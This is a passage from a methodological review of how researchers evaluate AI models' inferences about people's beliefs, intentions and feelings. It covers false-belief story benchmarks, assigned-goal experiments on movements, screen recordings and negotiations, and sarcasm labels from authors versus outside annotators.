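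The difference is also quite uncertain with samples of this size. If all the ratings were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 to 25 points. Ratings by the same person are not independent, so a proper analysis would compare each person's two acceptance rates.

The control can change which program looks best, as these further invented figures show.

| Program | Accepted by the person it describes | Accepted by strangers | Difference |
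|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Middling | 76% | 60% | 16 points |
| Bold | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The cautious program has the highest acceptance rate but has learned almost nothing about anyone in particular. The bold program has learned the most, but people reject four in ten of its statements, which could make it a worse assistant if it acts on them without asking. The difference also doesn't measure how many statements are true, because a statement that someone values their privacy can be true even if everyone else values theirs too.

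The result also depends on whose statements the evaluator borrows. If a doctoral student rates statements about a retired builder, a program can achieve a large difference just by knowing that one of them is a student. Statements about another doctoral student of the same age and department make a stricter test, because only knowledge beyond those shared characteristics helps. Statements about plain facts need separate treatment. "Works at a hospital" may distinguish one person from another, but a program that copies it from an email signature has inferred nothing about what that person believes or wants.

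An evaluator can apply the same control to independent reports by comparing an AI's guess about one storyteller's feelings with what other people reported after telling similar stories. Measuring how much worse the guess fits their reports than the storyteller's own would show how much of the model's empathic accuracy comes from knowing how people generally feel about such events.

None of the four endorsement studies describes using statements about other people in its main procedure. Shaikh and colleagues' participants rated statements from three versions of the program, all of which had read the participant's own email. Zhao and colleagues compared two programs that had both observed the rater's own screen. All the versions in Sapkota and colleagues' study worked from the same person's screenshots, and Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated inferences from their own conversations.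 A generous rater is likely to be generous to both programs in a comparison, so the result can show which one people prefer. It doesn't show how many of either program's statements about a stranger the same rater would have accepted as true of themselves.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their program's insights indirectly, by having an AI agent use them. Twelve other people rated the actions it proposed for their tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Actions based on the insights averaged 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on facts about the task, and both kinds averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This suggests that the insights helped, but one of the actions, dividing a report into small tasks with scheduled breaks, would help many people who find a report hard to write. Giving the agent another participant's insights would show whether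 the benefit depended on the insights being about the right person.

Even if people agreed much more often with statements about themselves than with statements about strangers, they might still have been persuaded. The man who cooked with friends would probably have rejected a statement about somebody else's hobby because he would not have recognised the behaviour. But he could recognise his own cooking and still accept a false explanation of it. To test for this, an evaluator could write a second explanation of the same behaviour, for example that cooking with friends helps him keep up his research. Half of a group of people with similar habits would see the first explanation, and half would see the second. If most people in both halves agreed with the explanation they saw, their agreement would be weak evidence of why they cook.

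## Stories in which the author fixes what characters believe

A story's author decides what its characters believe, so the correct answers are known without asking anyone. Psychologists have used such stories since the 1980s to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong, and researchers now use thousands of them to test language models. These answers can be more certain than any record of a real person's beliefs, but they describe only fictional people.

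### One story, worked through

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes the best-known story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will expect to find it when she comes back. Suppose Anne also watched Sally put the marble away.

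| Event | Marble is now in | Sally sees it | Anne sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble away | Basket | Yes | Yes |
| Anne moves the marble | Box | No | Yes |

A character keeps a belief until they see or hear something that changes it. Sally last saw the marble go into the basket, so she believes it is still there and will look there. This is a *false-belief test* because a reader who relied on their own knowledge instead of what Sally saw would say she will look in the box. The same rule applies to *second-order* questions, which ask what one character thinks another believes. Anne knows that Sally missed the move, so she thinks Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

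One more sentence in the story can change either answer.

| Added detail | Where Sally thinks the marble is | Where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sally secretly watches through the window | Box | Basket |
| Anne tells Sally about the move, and Sally plainly believes her | Box | Box |
| The box is glass and faces the door | Box, if Sally looks that way | Box, if Anne expects her to look |
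| Anne sends Sally a text about the move, and the story doesn't say whether she reads it | Open | Open |

Even in the original story, the answer depends on the unstated assumptions that Sally remembers where she put the marble and has no reason to suspect Anne. If Anne moved it every afternoon, Sally might go straight to the box. An author can state such assumptions in the story, but most authors leave them to the reader.

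Another kind of false-belief test uses a misleading label. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and should therefore expect chocolate. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) discusses a version in which the bag is transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, but models that had passed the original test still answered "chocolate". In another variant, an engineer finds a hard drive labelled as video, and her boss tells her that it holds audio and that she should ignore the label. According to the answer key, she believes her boss, which is probably right, but nothing in the story establishes it.

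### Writing stories by the thousand

Because the rule is mechanical, a program can write both the stories and the answer key. It logs who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things, works out each character's beliefs from the log, and turns the log into sentences. ExploreToM, a program from 2025, also searches for combinations of events that models get wrong. The ExploreToM paper reports accuracy as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B on these stories. Newer models have since replaced both.

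A generated answer key can still contain mistakes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits several collections, including Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM presents each of its 600 questions twice with different instructions, but for 138 questions the two copies have different stored answers. This affects 55 of the 120 questions with the most deeply nested beliefs, so a model that always gave both copies the same answer could score at most 77% on that group. Anyone can find such mistakes by rereading the story.

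You and colleagues also found that many questions are easier than they look. Suppose a question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, the reader can answer from that one event without tracking four separate points of view. Only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions depend on four different events, and 85% have the same answer as a question with fewer layers or as a question about the object's real location. For their own test, HopToM, they decided who would know about each event before writing the stories, so that every layer of the main questions depends on a different event.

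Most of the thoughts that interest evaluators are not about where an object is. In *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) cover intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge as well as beliefs. They considered recording real conversations and asking the speakers what they had been thinking, but rejected this because of the cost, the loss of privacy and the doubts Nisbett and Wilson had raised about self-reports. Instead, they had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, play both characters in a conversation, each with their own goal and personality.

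In a test by Shinoda and colleagues, a program starts a thought for the character before each spoken line, with words such as "I feel" or "I think that he/she feels". The model finishes the thought and then writes the line. The program deletes the thought before passing the line on, so neither character sees the other's thoughts. The deleted thought becomes the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about what the character felt, wanted or believed at that moment. The three wrong answers are the same character's thoughts from other moments in the conversation. Human annotators and GPT-4o mini checked the questions, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted, about 5,400 questions on 753 conversations. People answered 87.3% correctly. The best of nine models, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 77.9%, but the researchers warn that the comparison favours Llama models because a Llama model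 generated the test.

These characters cannot confabulate, because they have no thoughts apart from the written ones. But their words do not determine their thoughts the way events in the marble story determine Sally's belief. Someone who says "That sounds great" may be relieved or resentful. Other readers had to accept each answer, so the checks probably removed many of the thoughts that characters hid best. The answer key therefore depends partly on annotator consensus, and a high score mainly shows that a model can identify thoughts apparent from the conversation.

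### What a right answer is evidence of

In 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 had solved 75% of a set of false-belief tests, about as many as six-year-olds do. He concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the tests do not measure it. Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over such results comes from confusing whether a model gives the same answers as people with whether it reaches them in the same way. They illustrate the difference with multiplication. A program that looks up products in a table can answer only for the pairs of numbers in that table. Adding each failed question to the table raises the program's score without teaching it to multiply, and developers can likewise raise a language model's score by training it on published tests, without teaching it to reason about beliefs.

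Hu and colleagues think evaluators should focus on how models reach their answers. This matters even to someone who only wants correct inferences about users, because the method determines which new cases a model will get right.

Sahin and colleagues studied the method directly in two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. They copied the output of *attention heads*, components that move information between parts of a text, from one story to another and recorded which heads changed the answer. One group of heads detected when a character's belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the location. In Qwen, largely the same heads as in the first group responded when a photograph was out of date or when a variable in computer code held an old copy of a list. Adding a signal taken from the photograph stories changed answers about beliefs at least as much as adding one taken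 from the belief stories.

This is evidence that the models do more than repeat memorised stories, but it also suggests that they treat Sally's belief much like an old photograph of the room. That is enough to predict where Sally will look for the marble, but not to infer what she might conclude by reasoning, for example if she suspected Anne and knew where Anne usually hides things. Success on such stories is therefore weak evidence that a model can infer beliefs that people reached by reasoning. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

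A model may also pass by using patterns that human readers would never notice, such as a word that appears mostly in correct options. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, surveyed 16 studies and found that fewer than half had checked for this. None of the studies that had checked reported a model outperforming people. Soubki and Rambow then trained three small, old models on some questions from each of four tests and graded them on the rest. The models averaged between 93% and 100% on each part of the two tests whose creators had not checked for such patterns, and between 49% and 66% on the two whose creators had. In a simpler check on *ToMATO*, Shinoda and colleagues found that always choosing the option that shared the most words with the question scored 36.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

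Such small models probably had not learned to reason about beliefs, so their near-perfect scores are a good reason to distrust those two tests. The scores are weaker evidence about large models that are tested without being trained on the test, because those models may never have been exposed to its peculiarities. The tests may also just be easy, as Soubki and Rambow acknowledge. They accept that language models can infer mental states, and for them the open question is how reliably the models do so.

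A model that predicts people well may not use its predictions. In *Position*, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always made the same move. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. Llama-2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but scored 0.97 points per round less than perfect play, about the same as choosing at random. If it had countered the moves it predicted, it would have fallen only 0.05 points short per round. A later model trained to reason step by step, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, played almost perfectly but predicted only 64% of moves correctly.

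Riemer and colleagues conclude that tests should measure whether a model adapts to its partner, but accept that prediction is enough when the AI only informs a person who then decides. Newer models also adapt better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 played the same kind of game against opponents of increasing sophistication. It adjusted how deeply it reasoned about each opponent and did better than human players. Both studies used games with known payoffs, where the best response to a prediction is obvious. Outside such games, an assistant that correctly infers that someone is sad still has to work out whether they want company.

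In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent with a single account of how beliefs and desires cause actions. In the first setting, a character can take fruit from a nearby box or from a basket about 50 steps away. They varied what the character liked, what the character believed was in each container and what was really there, in all 243 combinations. GPT-4o's predictions matched a model of rational choice better than they matched simpler rules, such as always choosing the nearer container. The second setting replaced fruit with film genres and distance with time, with one film starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. If GPT-4o had applied the same principles to both settings, its answers in one should have correlated almost perfectly with its answers in the other.

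| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 |
| Desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Some of the difference may be reasonable, since a long wait for a film is not equivalent to a short walk. Muchovej and colleagues' other test avoids this objection. They had GPT-4o infer a character's beliefs or desires from an action, then checked whether it predicted the same action from those beliefs and desires. Its inferences and predictions did not fully agree in either setting. This check needs no answer key, so an evaluator could also use it on inferences about real people. However, they tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, so their results may not apply to current models.

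Defenders of the tests reply that failures can be as misleading as successes. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but was poor at recognising faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it made the right inference but tended not to commit to a conclusion. People also make more mistakes on altered stories like the one with the transparent bag, though fewer than the models did. Hu and colleagues point out that the extra detail tests knowledge of what transparency implies as well as reasoning about beliefs.

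In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) note that Kosinski included control stories to rule out simple shortcuts. They recommend ruling out more alternative explanations, such as learned associations, and building a case from many tests, as researchers on animal minds do. That seems the best response to all four critiques, because no single story can rule out every alternative.

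### Scores in 2026

Models had largely mastered the simplest stories by the time of GPT-5. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the place where the character believed the object was, while the older GPT-4o assigned it as little as 43%. HopToM is much harder. You et al. tested four models in September 2026, asking them to answer in their own words without extended reasoning. They also tested 20 people on three of the stories.

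| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| People | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

The people could not reread the stories while answering, so their scores partly measure memory. Extended reasoning raised the models' average to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. When the models used it only to record who knew about each event, and an ordinary program worked out the answers, the averages rose to 83.2% and 85.8%.

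The format can matter even more. When You and colleagues offered seven options per question, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on questions about the written stories, including some easier ones, rose from 34.0% to 92.4%. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy barely changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. The stories and correct answers were the same in both formats, so knowing the correct answers for certain does not guarantee a stable measure of a model's ability.

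### From characters to people

Some questions about real people closely resemble the marble story. Suppose a manager moves a meeting from two o'clock to three and emails everyone except Tom, whom she forgets. To predict when Tom will arrive, an assistant needs to track who knows what, and a good score on false-belief stories is some evidence that it can. A bad score is a stronger warning, because the stories include every relevant event, while a mailbox may leave some out, such as a colleague telling Tom about the change at lunch.

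Findings about intentions are harder to carry over from stories to real life. An author could write ten stories in which someone looks at flights to Lisbon, closes the page and messages a friend. In six of them the character intends to go, and in four the character is daydreaming. The answer key is certain for all ten, but an AI that sees only the browsing can do no better than 60%, by answering "intends to go" every time. That score depends on how many stories of each kind the author chose to write, so it doesn't measure how often real people who look at flights intend to travel.

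Stories could still teach an AI something useful about such cases if some of them, like the one with the unread text message, had no settled answer and the right response was that nobody can tell. HopToM's multiple-choice questions include the option "I don't know", but it is never correct. GPT-4 lost points on the faux pas test for refusing to commit to an answer, but an AI that has only watched someone look at flights should refuse to commit to one about what that person intends.

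## Real people given a goal by the experimenter

An experimenter can know what a real person is trying to do by assigning them a goal. The experimenter records the person's behaviour, then asks a human judge or a machine to infer the goal from the recording without seeing the instruction. The instruction is the answer key, and because it exists before the participant acts, it doesn't depend on their memory or self-knowledge. The evidence is also more lifelike than a story about a fictional character, because nobody wrote it to point towards an answer.

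### Pouring or drinking

*Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, 2016) used one of the simplest versions of this design. Seventeen people reached for a bottle on a table, either to pour water into a small glass or to drink from the bottle. Infrared cameras tracked 20 reflective markers on the hand. The researchers used these to calculate 16 measurements, such as wrist height and the gap between thumb and finger, at ten points during the reach. They ignored everything after the person lifted the bottle, when the goal would have been obvious.

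A *classifier*, a statistical rule that sorts cases into categories, correctly identified the goal of 92.3% of the movements, without using the movement being classified to set the rule. So people reach for a bottle differently depending on what they intend to do with it. But the rule may have used other reaches by the same person, so it might be less accurate for someone whose movements it hadn't used.

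Cavallo and colleagues tested separately whether people can see the difference. New participants watched clips that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, and chose between "drink" and "pour". Eighteen of them saw the 100 clips closest to the average movement for each goal and scored 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another 17 saw all 256 clips from half of the recordings and got 51.9% right, which could be luck.

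The researchers then used the first group's answers to build a model of how observers chose their answers. For example, observers tended to answer "pour" when the wrist was less than about 14 centimetres above the table late in the reach. The researchers picked 100 clips from the unused half of the recordings, choosing those that the model predicted people would judge most accurately. A third group got 67.7% of them right. The task and the answer key were the same, so the choice of clips probably accounts for most of the improvement.

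### What the evidence contains and what the judge uses

Cavallo and colleagues might have concluded that a reach does not reveal its purpose if they had tested only observers and shown them every clip, or that anyone can see the purpose if they had used only the classifier. An AI's low score is similarly ambiguous. The AI may have overlooked evidence that a better model would use, or the recording may have contained too little evidence for any model to do better. A classifier's accuracy gives a minimum for how much evidence the recording contains, since a better classifier might find more.

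Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023), in *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, made this comparison for individual observers. They described each of 60 clips by a list of 64 measurements, x, and used the formula

P(pour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·x)))

where b contains a weight for each measurement, b·x is the weighted sum and a is a constant. They fitted it once to predict the assigned goal, which showed which measurements were informative. Then they fitted it to each of 20 observers' answers, which showed which measurements that observer relied on. The information lay mainly in the height of the wrist, its sideways path and the angle of the back of the hand. Most observers used the height, and made a little use of the path. Few used the angle. An evaluator could fit the same two models to an AI's answers to find out what it is missing.

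An hour earlier, the same people had done a task that did not ask about intentions. They watched a clip, then saw a photograph of a man drinking or pouring and said which he was doing. They answered faster when the clip and the photograph matched. The size of this effect depended on how much each person could read from the clip, not on how much the clip contained. This suggests that people pick up some information about goals without being asked to. However, the clip and the photograph matched in 75% of trials, so participants had a reason to pay attention to the clip.

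When a study reports how well people read intentions from movement, it matters how the researchers chose the clips. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (Koul, Cavallo and colleagues, 2018), 20 people in a brain scanner identified the goal correctly 74% of the time when it was drinking and 73% when it was pouring. They saw only 90 of the 512 recorded movements, the ones that a model of observers predicted would be easiest. They also watched five clips in a row with the same goal before giving each answer. If they judged each clip separately and went with the majority, they could score 73% with an accuracy of only about 63% per clip.

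The ability to tell people's goals from their movements may disappear in ordinary scenes. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics Presented in Naturalistic Settings*, filmed four actors from across a table as they picked up a cup, either to drink from it or to put it somewhere else. The actors wore hats that hid their eyes. In a first experiment, 30 observers had a median score of 50.8%, with only weak evidence that they did better than chance. The researchers then preregistered a larger experiment and analysed answers from 49 people, who averaged 46.9%. This was strong evidence against any ability to tell the two goals apart in these clips. The average was further below 50% than luck would easily explain, so some movements may have misled people.

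This doesn't refute the earlier studies. Putting a cup down is a different alternative from pouring. Rutkowska and colleagues also did not measure the movements, so they acknowledge that they cannot say whether observers missed the information or the movements contained too little of it.

### Recovering a task from screen actions

To train programs that operate websites and phones, developers write instructions such as "Set an alarm" and record people carrying them out. Researchers who want software to infer users' goals can reuse these recordings. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) gave a model the screenshots and actions from two such collections and asked it to infer the instruction.

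Two descriptions of a task can differ in wording or in substance, so Berkovitch and colleagues defined what counts as a match. Task A *satisfies* task B if every reasonable way of completing A would also complete B. For example, "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", but not the reverse. Two descriptions match if each satisfies the other, and match partially if only one does. Two language-processing practitioners each described the goals of 50 web recordings and 50 phone recordings, as a test of how hard it is to infer goals from recordings.

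| | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: people and the instruction | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Web: one person and the other | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Phone: people and the instruction | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Phone: one person and the other | 94% | 4% | 2% |

On phones, the two people agreed with each other far more often than with the instruction. Their readings were usually sensible, but the recording lacked something that the instruction contained. If the instruction was "Turn WiFi on" and the WiFi was already on, the recording showed someone opening the settings and doing nothing, so the natural description was "Show WiFi settings". In one web recording, the instruction was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such truck was also the cheapest, and both people wrote that the user wanted the cheapest one.

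These figures limit what we can conclude from an AI's score. GPT-4 matched the instruction in 44% of web cases and 59% of phone cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 58% and 57%. Both models have since been superseded, and both had plenty of room to improve. But a newer model that matched 95% of the phone instructions would have to be supplying details that two careful people could not find in the recordings, perhaps because it had learned what kinds of instruction the developers liked to write. That would not help it understand a user who has no instruction. The 76% is only a rough ceiling, since it comes from two people and 50 recordings and could easily be ten points out.

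Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) treat the 80% and 76% as a practical upper bound in *Small Models, Big Results*, but mistakenly describe them as agreement between people. They wanted a model small enough to run on a phone, so that screen recordings could stay on the device. The model summarises each step separately, and a second, specially trained copy then infers the goal from the summaries. To score an inference, another model breaks it and the answer key into separate facts and calculates an F1 score from the overlap.

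On web recordings, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.752 with this method and 0.659 when it reasoned through the whole recording at once. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730. The 0.022 difference between the small model's best score and the large model's may be noise, because repeated scoring varied with a standard deviation of 0.016, but the small model did at least about as well.

Cohen and colleagues also had experts write down the goal they saw in each of 100 phone recordings, and graded the same methods against both the experts' answers and the goals participants had been given.

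| Method | F1 against the instruction | F1 against the experts' description |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, whole recording at once | 0.580 | 0.652 |
| Small model, trained directly on instructions | 0.565 | 0.590 |
| Small model, two stages | 0.596 | 0.701 |
| Large model, whole recording at once | 0.635 | 0.724 |

Every method scores higher against the experts' descriptions than against the instructions. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to noise in the instructions. For example, someone told to delete all emails from a certain sender may find that there are none, so the recording shows no sign of a deletion. Using the experts' description avoids penalising a model for missing what it could not have seen. However, the score then measures whether the model agrees with a sensible observer about what the person was trying to do, rather than whether it is right. An expert who watched the truck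 booking would probably have made the same mistake as the other two people, and a model that also made it would be graded as correct.

An answer key that includes details missing from the model's input can also do harm in training. Cohen and colleagues noticed that their second-stage model invented details because its training examples rewarded it for producing facts that weren't in the summaries, so they removed those facts from the training answers. Without this step, the model guessed more, and the extra guesses were wrong more often than right. The share of its stated facts that were correct fell from 0.814 to 0.756, while the share of true facts it found rose from 0.746 to 0.773.

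### Watchers who influenced what they saw

In all these studies, the judge saw a finished recording. An assistant that offers help, however, can change the behaviour it has to interpret. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes this happening in the Microsoft research that led to the 1997 Office Assistant. The researchers gave people tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally offer advice. The advice actually came from human experts in another room, who could see the user's screen but did not know the tasks.

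The experts could often work out what users wanted, sometimes with a sudden "Aha!" after some confusion, but they were usually uncertain. When they guessed wrong, many users still took the advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The expert took this as proof that the guess was right and gave more advice of the same kind, which led the user further from the task. With practice, the experts offered less advice and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

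If the researchers had graded the experts by what users did next, they would have counted some of these wrong guesses as correct. The assigned task gave them a record of the users' goals that the advice could not change. An assistant that learns from whether people engage with its offers, as Coco does, could also have its wrong guesses counted as correct. Its developers could check for this by testing it on users whose tasks they know.

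### Negotiators with private priorities

Negotiators, unlike spreadsheet users, often have reason to hide their goals. In the CaSiNo dataset, pairs of people negotiate over how to divide packages of food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each player privately receives a ranking of the three items and earns 5 points for each package of the first, 4 for the second and 3 for the third. There are six possible rankings, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

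Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, had models infer a player's order of priorities from the conversation. A general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters got the whole order right 37.3% of the time, and a model about a ninth of that size, trained on such negotiations, did so 53.8% of the time. The errors are hard to interpret without knowing how often the conversation reveals the order. A player who wants firewood most may say so at once, hint at it, or pretend to care about water to trade it later. Asking people to read the same conversations, as Berkovitch and colleagues did with screen recordings, would give some idea of how often the order can be inferred.

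Because exactly one of the six possible orders is correct, Cui and Lin could also grade the models' confidence throughout the negotiation. They used a Brier score averaged over the six orders. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives each order the same probability scores 0.139. A small model trained to state its probabilities scored 0.114. It was still overconfident, giving the order it rated most likely an average probability of 72.5% when that order was correct 51.8% of the time. The large model scored 0.194, worse than if it had given every order the same probability. Cui and Lin estimated its probabilities by asking it five times and counting the answers, a crude method that may explain part of the difference.

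A correct inference did not guarantee a suitable move. The small model rated the true order most likely in 116 of 181 decisions, but in 67 of those 116 it did not take the action that a simple planning rule recommended from the model's own stated probabilities. An evaluator who judged the model's understanding of its opponent from its bargaining would have got many of these cases wrong. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap in rock-paper-scissors, where a model predicted its partner's moves well but failed to exploit them.

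*NegotiationToM* (2024) uses the same negotiations but distinguishes the order a player received beforehand from a "local" order that follows the conversation round by round. Its questions are based on the local order, which resembles grading against the experts' descriptions of phone recordings. A model can fairly be expected to know the local order, but that order will differ from the real one when a player bluffs successfully.

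### What the instruction leaves out

An instruction records what the experimenter asked for, but participants may misunderstand it, forget part of it or give up. Berkovitch and colleagues manually checked the recordings they graded and rejected 17% of those from phones and about 5% of those from the web, mostly because the person had not followed the instruction or the screenshots were faulty. That check can't detect someone who completes the task while wanting something else. For example, a participant asked to price a weekend in Lisbon might be tempted to go, and the recording would still match the instruction. Asking participants "What were you trying to do?" at the end, before showing them any inference, would at least reveal the cases in which they remember a different goal from the assigned one.

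The instruction also omits people's reasons for following it. In the recordings that Scaliti and colleagues used, each person took ten sips from the bottle in a row and ten more later in the same session, and an assistant refilled it after every sip. By the twentieth sip, few of them can have been thirsty. An AI that inferred they intended to drink would be right, but one that inferred they wanted water would probably be wrong, and the answer key would not show this. Assigned goals therefore test inferences about intentions better than inferences about desires or motives, which here might include earning a fee or helping the experimenter. Repeating one action ten times may also make the movements more uniform, and so easier to classify, than they would be in everyday life.

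Goals change as people work. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 54 novices loosely defined tasks in programs such as Photoshop and PowerPoint and had them think aloud. Someone designing a slide may move a picture several times and then put it back, and the purpose of each move can't be read off the assigned task. The researchers therefore took the immediate goals from the participants' speech. A language model drafted descriptions and three wrong alternatives for each, and the researchers kept the 89% that passed their own check. Given only the video, the best of eight models chose the right description 71.4% of the time. This method combines an assigned goal for the session with a kind of self-report for each moment, but it relies on a model to interpret the speech.

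Assigned tasks are also simpler than everyday ones. Berkovitch and colleagues note that real users switch between tasks, get interrupted and sometimes struggle with the software, whereas each of their web recordings shows one successful task on one site. The grasping studies had only two possible goals, which were equally common. Suppose a classifier is right about 92.3% of grasps of each kind, but only 50 grasps in 1,000 are for drinking. It would correctly label 46 of those 50 and wrongly label 73 of the other 950 as drinking, so only 39% of its "drinking" labels would be right. It would also have no label for other goals, such as moving the bottle out of a child's reach.

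*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses two months of logs from 90 people's own phones instead of assigned tasks. When the software detected a switch between apps, the participant filled in a short statement of what they intended. (The researchers also had language models generate further examples, whose intentions are invented.) The participants really had their goals, but the answer key is again self-report, and being asked for a statement may have prompted some people to form a clearer intention than they had before. An evaluator could combine the two designs by having the same people do both assigned tasks and their own tasks on the same apps, and report their goals in both. The assigned tasks would show how often the reports match a known instruction, and the difference in the AI's scores between the two kinds of task would show how much it had benefited from the tidiness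 of the assigned ones.

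## Agreement among outside annotators

For most messages, photographs and recordings, researchers did not assign the people involved a goal and can no longer ask them what they felt or meant. Researchers usually show the material to outsiders instead and treat the most common answer as correct. Annotator consensus is cheap, and researchers can use it on almost any material. A few studies have also asked the people involved, so we can check how often the outsiders were right.

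### How a majority becomes an answer key

The procedure in *Sarc7* (2025) is typical. Four trained annotators independently sorted 690 sarcastic lines into seven types, such as deadpan and brooding. A label became final if at least three of them chose it. A fifth annotator then labelled every line, and the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa between this person's labels and the majority's.

The fifth annotator tests reliability, which is whether a new person with the same instructions would give the same labels. But because this person read the same lines with the same definitions, they would tend to misjudge a speaker in the same way as the first four. Low agreement may mean that the task is ambiguous, that several readings are valid or that annotators are inconsistent, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). High agreement rules out much of this, but it doesn't show that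 the labels are true. In an example from *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), annotators who judge whether pupils are engaged may agree with one another and all overlook the quiet ones. An AI trained on their labels will overlook those pupils too.

Two reliable panels can contradict each other. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), an AI system's ratings of summaries agreed strongly with one panel's ratings and were uncorrelated with another's. The panels had reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The paper does not establish which panel was right or why they differed. An evaluator who had hired only one panel would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and correcting for noise within that panel would not have revealed the disagreement.

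### Sarcasm as the writer meant it

Sarcasm has an *intended* meaning, which the writer usually knows, and a *perceived* meaning, which depends on the reader. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) collected both. They asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. The users explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it to say the same thing plainly. For 459 of the tweets, three outside annotators then judged whether each was sarcastic, and the majority vote determined the label.

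| | Annotators: sarcastic | Annotators: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

The annotators missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere, giving an F1 score of 0.616. Some tweets give an outsider little evidence of sarcasm. In one, someone thanks a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing and adds that they made their flight. The writer had accused them of lying about having a flight to catch. More annotators would not have helped, because none of them would have known what happened at the signing.

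F1 stays the same if the two sets of labels swap roles. So if an evaluator used the annotators' majority as the answer key, an AI that identified every author's intention would also score only 0.616, with 76 correct answers marked wrong. An AI that made the same mistakes as the annotators would score 1.

The annotators did not agree much with one another either, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair. Their majority vote agreed more closely with the authors (a kappa of 0.51 in the table), probably because voting cancelled some individual slips. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) describes a study with the opposite pattern. People wrote about emotional events from their own lives, and readers agreed with one another more than with the writers about how the writers had appraised those events. Agreement among annotators is therefore a poor estimate of their accuracy, since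 it can be higher or lower than their accuracy.

Oprea and Magdy also tested sarcasm detectors, all built before 2020, that had done well on earlier datasets.

| Detector | Source of the earlier labels | F1 on the earlier dataset | F1 on authors' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIARN | Hashtags | 0.874 | 0.364 |
| 3CNN | A sarcasm tag on Reddit | 0.788 | 0.286 |
| SIARN | Hashtags, then annotators | 0.741 | 0.342 |
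| Dense-LSTM | Hashtags, then annotators | 0.666 | 0.318 |

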